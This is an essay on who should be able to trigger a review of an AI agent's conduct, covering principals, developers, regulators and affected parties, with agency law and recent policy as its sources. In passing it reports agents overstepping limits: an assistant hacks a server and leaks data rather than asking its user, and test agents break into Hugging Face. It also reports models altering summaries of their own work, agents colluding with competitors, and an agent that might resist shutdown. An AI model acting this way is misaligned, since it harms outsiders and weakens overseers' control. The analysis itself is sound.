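# Who may start a review of an AI agent's conduct: principals, deployers and affected parties

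## What it means to start a review, and who the parties are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf by taking actions through tools, accounts or other systems, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and handle payments, and individuals use them to run errands online. When an agent goes wrong, such as by sending confidential information or deleting needed files, someone has to find out what happened and put it right.

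A review is an examination of what an AI agent did, by someone who can require an answer or a correction. A trigger right is the right to start a review, which is separate from the power to conduct it or impose its consequences. Much of the writing on accountability for AI agents concerns the evidence a review needs or who should pay after it, but who may start one is a prior question. The trigger right could plausibly belong to the person the agent works for, the company that built it, a regulator, the person it harmed, or anyone who saw what it did. The dispute over who should hold it predates AI agents, since lawyers and political scientists have long argued about who may call an official to account.

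### One email and the people around it

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary failure in which a company's agent searches customer records, calls an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for the employee who runs it. A day later the recipient reports that the email disclosed information the company should have kept confidential. To add detail to their example, suppose the company is a furniture retailer, the recipient is a customer waiting for a wardrobe, and the information concerned a woman who once took in a parcel for a neighbour. A driver had put her name, her phone number and the hours when she is usually at home into the delivery notes, and the agent copied them into the email. She has never bought anything from the retailer and does not know that the email exists.

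The retailer is the principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and takes instructions from. It is also the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use and sets its permissions, because its own staff connected the agent to the delivery notes and let it send email. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent (European Union legislation calls this role the "provider"), in this case an AI company that the retailer pays monthly. The woman in the delivery notes is an affected party, someone outside the delegation whose interests are affected by what the agent did. The recipient is harder to classify, because the email did him no harm, but he holds the only copy outside the retailer and nobody would be looking into the email if he hadn't called.

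Real chains are usually longer than this. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* (2026), a commentary in The Business Times by the technology chief of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, lists the builder of the model, the builder of the tools around it, the platform, the cloud host, the deploying business, the end user, and outsiders who never agreed to be involved. Contracts settle who pays whom among the companies, but they bind only those who signed them, so the woman in the delivery notes has little to invoke.

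The roles also combine in different ways. The same commentary retells an example from a discussion paper that a Singapore working group of lawyers and technologists published in May 2026. A woman tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight, then goes to sleep. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. The principal is the woman, a private person who gave a harmless instruction, and the deployer is whichever company offers the assistant and sets its permissions.

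When a developer tests its own agent, one company is principal, developer and deployer at once. If the agent under test has a live mail account, an outsider is as exposed as the woman in the delivery notes. But one organisation holds the instructions, permissions, model and logs, and no customer or supplier has a contractual right to question it. Any scheme that relies on the deployer to check the developer, or on the principal to check the deployer, therefore cannot work in this case.

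### Accountability as a relationship

The word "accountability" has many meanings in ordinary use, from openness to good behaviour. Bovens, writing about European Union institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given official or agency was accountable at all. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

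Each element excludes some cases. If the retailer publishes a blog post about the leaked phone number, it informs the public, but no particular body can question it, so the post provides transparency but not yet accountability. If the retailer answers a journalist voluntarily, the obligation is missing. Accountability in this sense also concerns past conduct. A rule that a human must approve every outgoing email would be a control on the agent, and perhaps a good one, but it would not require anyone to account for what the agent has already done.

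Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" so that his definition would include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are still effective at securing redress. He did insist that some consequence be possible, even if none follows in the particular case, because that possibility distinguishes being called to account from volunteering information.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, apply this definition to AI agents. They argue that a log may serve as evidence in an accountability procedure but cannot replace it. Of the 63 public research papers, technical documents and governance sources on agent systems that they examined, 37 clearly showed traces for monitoring the agent, and one clearly showed a way for someone to contest an action. They chose sources rich in technical detail, and companies may have complaint procedures that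 such sources don't cover. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often people can contest an action, though it is a fair indication of what builders write about.

In Bovens's account, the actor is a person or an organisation. An AI agent can explain its email on request, but it cannot have an obligation to do so, so the actor in the email case is the retailer or the developer, and the agent's output is part of the evidence. Bovens notes that courts and regulators often treat large organisations in a similar way, holding the organisation to account for the collective outcome so that they don't have to establish which official did what. His definition also doesn't require the forum, which calls the actor to account, to be the principal that delegated to the actor. Parliament is a minister's principal, but a court is not the principal of the people it judges, and a medical tribunal is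 not a doctor's principal.

### Four powers that are easy to confuse

Bovens's definition starts with an actor already before a forum and doesn't specify who brings the matter there. Arguments about that tend to go wrong because people use "starting a review" to mean four separate powers.

Reporting a concern means telling somebody about it. The recipient of the email did this when he rang the retailer, which could have thanked him and closed the ticket. The trigger right is the right to compel a review, which means putting somebody under a duty to look into the matter and answer. Deciding the review means settling what happened and whether it was wrong. Imposing consequences means enforcing the result, for instance by cutting off the agent's access to the delivery notes or ordering the retailer to pay.

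One body can hold several of these powers, but it need not. Bovens describes how many audit offices can scrutinise an agency and expose waste but must leave enforcement to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. Similarly, if a statute obliged a regulator to examine any complaint from a person whose data an agent had disclosed, but only a court could fine the retailer, the woman in the delivery notes would hold only a trigger right. The retailer's head of customer service, by contrast, can open an inquiry, decide it and switch the agent off.

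This separation helps ease a common worry about a wide trigger right, which is that any angry customer could shut down a useful agent. A customer would have that power if they could also decide the review and impose its outcome. The right to start a review only gets the customer an answer and places a burden, large or small, on the retailer.

The line between reporting and compelling is less firm, because it depends on what a complainant has to show. Standing is the connection to a case that a person must show before a forum will hear them. Standing, fees and preliminary checks are all filters, meaning conditions that limit which complaints lead to a review. A trigger right is worth hardly more than a right to report if the filter is strict enough, while every report compels a review if there is no filter at all.

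### What discipline can mean for software

Discipline means any consequence that may follow a review. The agent may be corrected, paused, stripped of permissions, retrained or withdrawn from use. People and companies may owe compensation or face penalties.

Different parties can make different corrections. The retailer set the agent's permissions, so it can pause the agent within minutes or remove its access to the delivery notes. Usually only the developer can retrain the model, and retraining may affect every other business that uses it. Retraining would also be the wrong remedy if the fault lay in the retailer's own instructions. A review therefore has to reach the party that can act on its finding. A complainant who can compel an answer only from the retailer may learn that the fault lies with another company, which does not have to answer her.

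Penalties fall on people and companies because an agent owns no money and, as the Business Times commentary puts it, "cannot be sued, jailed or struck off". Air Canada once tried to make its chatbot responsible instead. In 2022 a traveller, Jake Moffatt, asked the chatbot how the airline's bereavement discount worked and got a wrong answer. When the airline refused him the discount, he took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay.

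Changing the software also does not help someone it has already harmed. Retraining the agent, for example, will not make the woman's phone number private again.

Making a company pay whenever its agent does damage would not replace a review, because someone would still have to examine the conduct to find out what went wrong and which permission to remove. The commentary makes a different objection to automatic payment, that a company which tested its agent thoroughly would be just as liable as one that released its agent before it was ready. This seems too quick, because a well-tested agent should cause fewer incidents, so its owner should pay less often.

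### Accountable to whom?

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish two views of who may hold the powerful to account. On the delegation model, the people who entrusted the power may do so, because power is legitimate only if somebody authorised it for a purpose and only while it serves that purpose. On the participation model, the people affected by the power may do so. This model holds that people should be free to decide matters that concern them, since nobody else knows or cares for their interests as well, and that each should have an equal say when a decision has to be collective.

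The models differ on what counts as a fault, as well as on who may complain about it. Grant and Keohane divide the delegation model in two. In the principal–agent version, the delegate is an instrument, and the relationship fails when the delegate departs from what the principal wants. In the trustee version, the delegate has discretion and is judged on whether it stayed within the limits of its office and served that office's purposes. A judge who defies the government that appointed her may therefore do very well by the trustee test, even though the principal–agent version would count her defiance as a failure.

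If the retailer in the email example only wanted complaints about late wardrobes answered by the evening, then on the principal–agent version the agent has done well and there is nothing to review. A trustee standard would count the disclosure as a fault if the duties that came with access to the delivery notes included protecting personal data. On the participation model, the woman has a claim whatever the retailer wanted.

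In a democracy the two models rarely conflict, because the voters who delegate power are also the people who live under it, and an election serves both purposes. Grant and Keohane focus on cases where the two groups differ. Governments created the World Bank, fund it and control its board. When senior Bank officials severely antagonised the United States government, they had to resign, which is how the delegation model is supposed to work. The Bank also speaks of empowering poor people, but a bank that answers to poor people is a different institution from one that answers to the US Treasury Secretary. An AI agent working in a company is more like the World Bank than a parliament in this respect, because the retailer delegated the work but the woman in the delivery notes bore the result.

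Grant and Keohane use an example about oil to illustrate a well-known difficulty with the participation model. If being affected by a decision were enough to give someone a right to take part in it, everyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Somebody has to decide who counts as affected, and strangers have no shared citizenship to use as the test. The delegation model leaves out many powerful bodies, including multinational firms, because they never received their power from anyone who could claim to represent the people it affects.

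Practice mixes delegation and participation. Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms in world politics. They class hierarchy, supervision, funding and law as relying mainly on delegation, and markets, peers and public reputation as forms of participation. They add that law has a participatory element wherever citizens can sue the powerful. A right for affected parties to start a review would be the same kind of element.

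### Patrols and alarms

A party with the right to start a review must first learn that there is something to review. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress can keep watch over the federal agencies to which it delegates, and most later work relies on this distinction. With police patrols, Congress routinely inspects agencies on its own initiative by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. With fire alarms, it sets up arrangements for citizens and interest groups to watch the agencies and complain when something is wrong. At the retailer, having an employee read a sample of the agent's sent mail every Friday would be a police patrol, whereas the recipient's phone call was a fire alarm.

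McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms, so a Congress that looks idle may be overseeing its agencies quite well. Magazinnik explains the reasoning in *The Bureaucracy* (2020), a lecture for an MIT course. Legislators want to be re-elected, so they seek credit and avoid blame. Patrols are expensive and turn up many matters that no voter cares about. Alarms shift the work of watching to people with a stake in the outcome, and bring legislators cases where stepping in will earn them some gratitude.

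The argument that relying on complaints saves effort applies at least in part to AI agents. An employee who samples the sent mail will read many harmless messages, whereas a recipient who complains identifies the bad one directly, though software that reads every message may change that comparison. The argument that overseers earn credit for fixing mistakes applies less well. A member of Congress gains by fixing an agency's mistake because voters see the agency as separate from the member. A retailer that fixes its own agent's mistake mostly draws attention to it, and may prefer not to receive the complaint at all. A regulator's position is much closer to the legislator's.

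Congress does not always follow this pattern either. Legislators do a great deal of oversight without a complaint, through hearings, budget riders and appointments. In *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* (2025), Bellodi used data on 13 million public comments on proposed agency rules and found that members of Congress respond selectively to the alarms they receive.

The alarm system in the 1984 account includes more than a way to report problems. Magazinnik lists access to information, standing to challenge administrative decisions in court, and help for scattered people to act together. Standing goes well beyond reporting, because a court must deal with a proper claim whether or not any legislator is interested. By contrast, in the formal model of *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), the alarm only sends a signal, which the legislator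 can ignore. "Alarm" can therefore mean a power to report or a power to compel a response, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

Lupia and McCubbins also explain why a principal needs information about its delegate. The principal can get it by monitoring directly, by asking the delegate, or by listening to informed third parties. Monitoring takes up the time that delegation was meant to save, the delegate may not want to tell, and third parties may misreport for their own reasons, so an alarm is useful only when there is reason to believe it. If all three sources fail, delegation amounts to abdication, because the principal may still have every power to reward and punish but not know which to use. The retailer was in that position on the evening the email went out, when it could have switched the agent off at any moment but didn't know that it should.

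### Five positions

There are five competing views on who should have the right to trigger a review. The first gives it to the principal, here the retailer, on the ground that the agent is its instrument and it should decide when to examine that agent. The second gives it to developers and deployers, because they have the logs and permissions and can change the agent. The third gives it to a public authority, which would choose the cases to examine, while everyone else, including the recipient of the email and the woman in the delivery notes, could only send it information. The fourth gives it to affected parties, so the woman could compel a review even if the retailer, the developer and the regulator would all prefer not to have one. The fifth gives it to anyone with evidence, on the ground that the person who notices a problem, like the recipient, is often neither the one who delegated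 the task nor the one who was harmed.

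## First view: the principal should decide when its agent is reviewed

On the first view, the furniture retailer decides whether anyone examines the email its agent sent. The customer who received it and the woman mentioned in the delivery notes can contact the retailer, but it owes neither of them an inquiry.

The argument starts from the definition of an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) takes its definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law that courts often follow. Under this definition, an agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. If the principal has control, it seems to follow that the principal decides when to inspect the work, much as an employer decides when to read a clerk's letters.

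The principal also knows what it asked for. The fault lies in the retailer's instruction if it told the agent to paste the driver's notes into every reply, and in the agent if it was told to leave them out. Someone who has only the email can't tell which happened. Finding out means opening the logs, which contain other customers' messages, supplier prices and whatever the employee typed in a hurry. A personal agent's logs would be even more sensitive, since they may cover someone's mail, bank account and medical appointments.

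Supporters of this view also argue that an agent cannot be loyal if it has to answer to strangers. Suppose a woman sends an agent to buy a used car and tells it to pay no more than $9,000. If the seller could demand an account of the agent's conduct halfway through, he would learn her limit, and she would do better to haggle for herself. Agency law guards against this. The Restatement forbids an agent to support the other side in a transaction or to use the principal's confidential information for a third party.

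An agent can be loyal to its principal and still answer to others. A lawyer owes loyalty to a client but also answers to the court, and agency law requires obedience only to lawful instructions. The car example supports a rule that the seller should not read the logs, especially before the sale. A reviewer could follow that rule and still act on the seller's complaint. The arguments from knowledge and privacy are stronger, but they concern who must take part in a review and who may see the evidence. They don't show that only the principal may ask for one.

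### How agency law works

Agency law is easiest to follow with a person in the agent's place, so suppose that a clerk at the retailer wrote the email.

The clerk's actual authority covers what the retailer told her to do and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. Instructions are never complete, so under the Restatement, the agent is to infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants. If her manager tells her to answer every complaint about late deliveries by the evening, she may look up the delivery record without being told to. She probably may not pass on a neighbour's phone number, because a reasonable clerk would know that the retailer didn't want that.

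Apparent authority protects the people the clerk deals with. If the retailer's own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that the clerk can grant refunds, a refund she grants binds the retailer, even if her manager had privately forbidden it. The outcome depends on what the principal showed the outsider, so the principal's private knowledge of its instructions, which seemed to be a reason to leave reviews to the principal, does not settle the question.

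A principal may ratify an act that the agent had no authority to perform, and the act then counts as authorised from the start. The principal takes on the act's burdens as well as its benefits, so the retailer cannot keep a customer's money and disown the promise that persuaded the customer to pay. A principal who ratifies an act without knowing the material facts is not bound, which gives a careful principal some reason to check them before approving.

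The clerk also owes duties to the retailer. She must obey lawful instructions and stay within her authority. The duty of loyalty requires her to act for the retailer's benefit in everything connected with the job. She may not profit personally from its transactions, side with the other party, compete with the retailer, or use its property or secrets for herself or anyone else. She must keep accounts and tell the retailer facts it would want to know, including her own breaches. If the two dispute whether she disclosed enough, she has to show that she did. The retailer can end the relationship by revoking her authority.

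Together these rules give the principal a nearly complete right of review. It can demand an account, compare the account with its instructions and dismiss the agent. Strangers have none of these powers, but agency law has always given them some recourse, because a human agent who wrongs someone is personally liable to the victim, whatever the principal thinks of her work.

### What carries over to software

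Kolt uses agency law to diagnose problems and sets aside whether it applies directly to AI agents. Similarly, Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look to computer science for ways to meet it.

Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person or an organisation with legal capacity, and must agree to act. Software meets neither requirement, so the retailer has a legal relationship only with the company that supplies its agent, not with the agent itself. Any duty of loyalty or obedience must therefore come from the agent's design or from rules that bind companies.

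Authority carries over well to AI agents, and in one respect software improves on the clerk, who could walk into the wrong filing room. An AI agent usually reaches other systems through an application programming interface, or API, a fixed set of requests that a system will accept. Desai and Riedl argue that APIs can therefore address concerns about authority and misbehaviour without the incentives and penalties that govern people. Instructions are still hard to interpret, however. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The user has not specified the platform, goods, customers or kind of marketing, so the agent must choose them all.

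The duty to disclose is awkward to apply to AI agents. It covers what an agent knows or should know, and Kolt notes that researchers have yet to work out what an AI agent knows or whether it reports that accurately. But software, unlike a human clerk, can record every step it takes.

Loyalty is even harder. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But a principal can lose out even if its agent has no such interests, because private companies build the leading agents, and an agent might use a customer's confidential information to write personalised marketing or to train another model. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no counterpart to the legal duties concerning loyalty and conflicts of interest, and propose adding them to alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour towards human values. Their article opens with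 two definitions that show how wide the gap is. The computer science textbook describes only an agent that picks whatever action it expects to maximise its performance measure. The Restatement also includes the principal and the third parties with whom the agent deals.

An agent's personal liability does not carry over to software, so applying agency law to AI agents leaves the principal's rights roughly as they were but removes the victim's claim against the agent. This matters more for the first view than its supporters might expect. Letting the principal decide when its agent is reviewed was tolerable for clerks because outsiders could bring a claim against the clerk. The same rule is harsher on outsiders when the agent is a program, because they no longer have that option.

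### Permissions, logs and revocation

In practice, a principal controls an AI agent through permissions that limit what it can reach, logs that record what it did, and the power to revoke its access. Authenticated delegation combines these by giving the agent a digital credential that other systems can check.

The June 2026 discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill on agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers, describes what such a system would need. The user authorises the agent for a limited purpose. The agent presents a credential showing who authorised it and for what, and the platform verifies the agent's identity and registration. The system keeps an auditable record of each action. If the user withdraws permission, the platform is notified in real time. This notice fixes an old weakness of revocation, since a dismissed clerk may keep her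 apparent authority with suppliers who haven't heard that she has left.

Agents can also delegate to other agents, and Kolt asks whether an agent created by another agent should report only to its creator or also to the human at the top. The draft would bar an agent from delegating its authority without the user's express permission, and would place the same duties on any delegate. Without such a rule, a principal could open a review and find that the relevant decision was made by a system that had no duty to report to it.

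For a company, much of this is routine. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises in-house lawyers to list every agent and credential in the organisation, limit each agent to the access it needs, and require logging and incident notification in supplier contracts. The retailer could have prevented the leak by letting the agent read delivery dates but not drivers' notes.

But a credential shows only that an agent had permission to act. The retailer's agent had permission to read the notes and send email, so an automatic check of its actions against its permissions would have found nothing wrong. Somebody had to read the message and recognise that the phone number did not belong there.

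### Loyalty by statute

The AI AGENT Act comes closest to turning the first view into law. When Senator Mark Warner released the draft on 29 June, his office quoted him as saying that agents "must be accountable to the people they serve" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He has consumers in mind as the principals, and the threat to them is a shopping assistant that secretly works for the platform. Goodman (2026) calls this a double agent in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*.

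The draft would require an agent to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations. The agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense or cause the user foreseeable harm. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, record its actions in real time, and show the user those records on request. Companies could not remove these duties through their terms of service. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) summarizes these requirements as a duty of loyalty to the user.

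The registry covers the companies that offer agents. A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents could use the special interfaces that large platforms would have to open to them. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it complies, and would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration or have an approved certification body do so. A certified provider would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. The FTC could remove a provider from the registry if it broke the duties or offered an agent that did.

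A consumer's agent normally runs on somebody else's computers, so the user needs the right to see its records in order to investigate it. The complaints clause would let users, platforms and agents file complaints with the FTC, but it does not itself oblige the FTC to investigate, so it creates a right to report more than a right to trigger a review. The clause does not list outsiders, although the draft defines user data as information that someone could link to any specific person. A shopping agent that leaked a neighbour's phone number might therefore breach its duty to protect user data, but the neighbour could not file a complaint under the clause.

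Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate record. Davis Wright Tremaine described it as pending there that month. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Warner cited the incident when presenting the bill. But the incident is a poor argument for making agents accountable to the people they serve, because these agents served OpenAI. A duty of loyalty to OpenAI would have given Hugging Face no right to an inquiry.

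### Can the principal keep watch?

Giving the principal sole charge of reviews makes sense only if the principal can tell when to hold one. Kolt doubts that it can, and examines each of the usual methods of controlling an agent.

Employers align a worker's interests with their own by offering bonuses and threatening penalties. An AI agent does not care about money unless someone builds it to, and doing so would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to remove. Disloyalty is a common reason human agents fail, but AI agents often fail because they can't do the task, and a bonus would not help with that.

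An agent's speed and scale make it hard to monitor. Some work, such as the many small decisions involved in running an online shop, is hard to judge even with plenty of time. People are also poorly placed to check a system they bought because it outperforms them. Other AI agents can do the checking, but they may share the faults of the agents they check, and people who trust them may stop looking. Even when monitoring finds a problem, someone must still act on it.

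Enforcement after the fact relies on dismissal, punishment and disgrace. Dismissing an agent may disrupt any important work that depends on it, and an agent that is capable enough might resist. Punishment and disgrace do not deter software that values neither freedom nor reputation.

Goodman adds a difficulty specific to loyalty. A shopper weighs price against quality, ethics and taste, often inconsistently, and an agent has to guess at the balance. If it picks a more expensive product from the platform's own brand, the purchase alone doesn't show whether it misread the shopper or was biased towards the platform. Goodman doubts that agents can yet produce a reliable record of why they acted.

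Any reviewer would face many of these problems. A regulator cannot deter software with threats either, and a stranger has less access to the logs than the principal does. Kolt also lists advantages that software has over people, including automatic records, developers' access to an agent's intermediate reasoning, and experiments that nobody could run on an employee. So the argument counts against letting only principals start a review, but it does not show that they make bad reviewers. If a principal often fails to notice that something went wrong, a rule that waits for the principal to act leaves those problems unexamined.

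### When the harm pays

In the cases so far, the principal wanted to know what its agent did. The view is harder to defend when the principal profits from the agent's misconduct and so may not want it reviewed.

Kolt gives several examples from online retail. An agent may discriminate unfairly on price, buy goods that do serious environmental damage, or learn to collude with a competitor's agent at the expense of consumers. In each case the principal profits. The duty of loyalty doesn't address these harms, because the agent has served the principal's interests. A principal that understood exactly what was happening would have even less wish to start a review, so ignorance doesn't explain the lack of one.

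Supporters of the first view can reply that the law already deals with this by making principals pay. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for wrongs that an agent commits within its actual authority or that the principal later ratifies. It is also liable if its own negligence in selecting, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent caused the harm. A principal that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for it, so nobody else needs the power to force a review.

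The strength of that reason depends on how many victims claim. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly tells 1,000 customers that they have no right to an $80 refund for a late delivery, which saves the retailer $80,000. If every customer recovers the refund, the retailer gains nothing. If only one in ten does, it keeps $72,000, and a court would have to award each successful customer ten times the loss to remove the profit. The share may be even lower, because the customers believed the agent and the evidence that it told everyone the same thing is in the retailer's logs.

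Liability can also discourage principals from checking on their agents. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, quoted by Kolt, argues that if liability depends on how much control a principal exercises, operators could escape it "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". The rule on negligent supervision is a better basis, since it makes failing to check a fault in itself. But it covers only harm that the principal could have foreseen, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Kolt would rather place liability on whoever could best have prevented the harm and has the means to repair it, which will often be the developer or deployer.

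Even where liability works as intended, it does not justify giving the principal the exclusive right to decide when its agent is reviewed. The principal risks having to pay only if an injured outsider can bring a claim, and a court that hears the claim will examine what the agent did. The argument from liability therefore relies on a review started by someone other than the principal.

### Who holds this view

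Neither Kolt, nor Desai and Riedl, nor Warner's bill gives the principal sole control over reviews. A reader can construct that position from agency doctrine, but it is useful mainly for showing the doctrine's limits.

Kolt rejects "single-minded loyalty" as the goal for AI agents, arguing that an agent devoted to one user can harm everyone else, and wants outside auditors to have more access to the underlying models. Desai and Riedl are closer to the first view. They want agents to explain their actions so that users can correct mistakes and sometimes prevent them, which puts the user in charge of correction. But they also think a responsible agent answers to communities and third parties as well as users. Warner's bill uses the language of loyalty but has the FTC assess compliance regularly, whether or not any user has complained.

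These writers do support the weaker claim that the principal should always be among those who can start a review. How much this right adds depends on who the principal is. The retailer can already question its own staff, read its logs and switch its agent off, so the right adds little. A consumer whose assistant runs on a company's servers may have none of those powers, so a right to see the records and demand an answer would be a real gain for her.

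## Second view: developers and deployers should run reviews themselves

The second view is that the companies that build and run agents should decide when to review them. This is because the company behind a consumer's assistant, unlike the consumer, usually keeps the logs, employs people who can interpret them, and can switch the agent off. The furniture retailer could already review its agent as the principal, so the main change in its case is that the AI company supplying the agent could also start a review.

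The AI company can investigate in ways that nobody else can. To find out why the agent copied a neighbour's phone number into an email, it may need to run the task again with different delivery notes, or compare two versions of the model. The AI company also serves many businesses, so if agents at forty shops copy names out of delivery notes, it can see that its model has a fault when each shop sees only one odd email.

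Some misconduct gives nobody outside the company a reason to complain. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI found 27 instances of a model altering the summaries it used to continue its own work. A scheme that started reviews only when a victim complained would probably have missed them.

Supporters can also argue that opening the records to others is dangerous. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive.

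These arguments support a duty on developers and deployers to hold reviews, and a role for them in any review that someone else starts. But they would also need a reliable reason to look for their own mistakes before the decision to start a review could be left to them alone.

### Dividing duties by control

If companies review themselves, each needs to know which part of the agent's conduct to examine. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, takes up a similar question about liability in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the discussion paper that contains the example of the midnight class. The paper summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, whom IMDA brought together that spring. The group asked what each party controlled and what it could reasonably have done to stop the assistant from hacking the server.

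The model's developer chose the training data and ran the safety tests. It could have trained the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and it could have warned other companies about the remaining weaknesses. The company offering the assistant combined the model with other tools, so it could have tested the whole agent and given the user a way to approve risky steps. The maker of the browser tool may have had less to do, because its tool correctly carried out the actions the agent selected.

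The user controlled her instructions, and she had told the agent to ask her before any high-impact action. Its recorded reasoning indicates that it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. The group suggested judging her by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user" and worried that watching the agent constantly would be a heavy burden.

Members disagreed about how much to expect of the model's developer. Some would limit its duties to general risks such as bias and data leaks, since it cannot foresee every use, and would expect more of the deployer, which knows the task. Others replied that the developer has the most control over the model and should build in stronger safeguards. The group also accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. This is a problem for the second view because, if each company reviews only its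 own part, each may truthfully report that it found no fault, and nobody will have examined how the parts worked together.

The group also lists the cloud company that owned the server and the people whose data leaked. It describes them as having limited control and says they may challenge a decision or seek a remedy. So people with limited control can bring a challenge even under a scheme that assigns duties by control.

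Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, divide control among the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform where the user has an account. They ask who should decide whether an agent may operate that account, such as whether an online shop may lock out a customer's shopping agent. In their model, the three parties must invest before they can foresee and write down everything that might happen. Whoever has the power to decide the unforeseen cases can then bargain for a larger share of the gains.

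If the platform has that power, it can threaten to exclude the agent after the user and the provider have spent money adapting to the platform. The user and provider expect this, so they spend too little on adapting. If the user has the power, the threat is weaker, but the provider spends too little on safety because some of the harm falls on the platform and on third parties. Zhang and Xu prefer certification as a compromise. An agent that meets requirements such as user authorisation, revocability and auditability gets protected access, and the platform may refuse any other agent. Zhang and Xu support this proposal with simulations, which they present as illustrations of the model, not as estimates from real disputes.

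Their model does not cover reviews, but the problem with safety spending also applies to them. Suppose a $40,000 investigation would let an AI company prevent $100,000 of harm, of which the company would bear $30,000. The investigation is worth doing, but a company that counted only its own losses would not do it. Bad publicity or a court order to compensate the people harmed could change that calculation, but expertise and access to the logs would not.

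### Terms that pass responsibility to customers

Kolt's proposal to place liability on whoever could best have prevented the harm would bring the company's losses closer to the full amount of the harm. Commercial terms often reduce the company's losses instead. In the Singapore example, the company offering the assistant tells users that the agent may take unexpected actions and that they remain responsible for what it does.

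IMDA's group expected companies with more bargaining power to use warnings to pass on risk at every stage. The developer warns the company that builds the assistant, which warns the user, who cannot pass the risk on to anyone else. The group worried most about consumers, who may not understand the risks or be able to avoid them. Singapore and some other jurisdictions have laws that limit disclaimers, and members asked whether a company should be able to escape responsibility for a bad outcome just by warning that it might happen.

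The second view says that responsibility should go with control. Terms that make the user responsible while the company keeps the logs and the off switch weaken the case for this view. The company then has less reason to look into a complaint, and the user has more reason to but can't see what happened.

People who never signed these contracts would have to bring a claim such as negligence, and many in the group thought it would be hard to prove which company's part had caused the damage.

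The group discussed letting a victim claim against any of a defined set of companies. One company might pay first and then recover money from the others according to their share of responsibility. This would give the companies a strong reason to investigate one another that separate internal reviews do not provide. Members disagreed on whether liability without proof of fault suits AI agents, and they expected that choosing which company pays first would be difficult. The paper makes no policy recommendation.

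### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment in its own models. Misalignment here means behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

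Any OpenAI employee may flag a possible incident to the safety and alignment teams. Investigators then try to establish what happened, what they still don't know, and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They also consider whether to tell the public, and put the case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
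| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require notice to third parties or a broader safety review | No fixed limit |

OpenAI placed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in the last group. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) describes that track as intended particularly for cases involving third parties. The people with the strongest interest in a quick answer are therefore likely to have their cases on the only track without a deadline. The lack of a deadline is sensible, since a complicated incident may take months to understand. But OpenAI could set a deadline for telling an affected party that an investigation exists, even if it could not promise when it would end.

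An employee can flag a concern but cannot compel a full investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, reports go to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. An employee can also ask for public disclosure, but ITPro notes that technical staff make that decision.

These accounts describe a way for employees to bring a case into review but none for outsiders, whom they mention only as people an incident may have affected. OpenAI does take other kinds of report from the public. Its *CVE assignment policy*, named after a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers technical security flaws that outsiders find in its products. The policy excludes problems with a model's behaviour and encourages people to report those through separate channels. It is unclear whether such a report can enter one of the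 three tracks. Even if it can, the sender would have a right to report but no evident right to an investigation.

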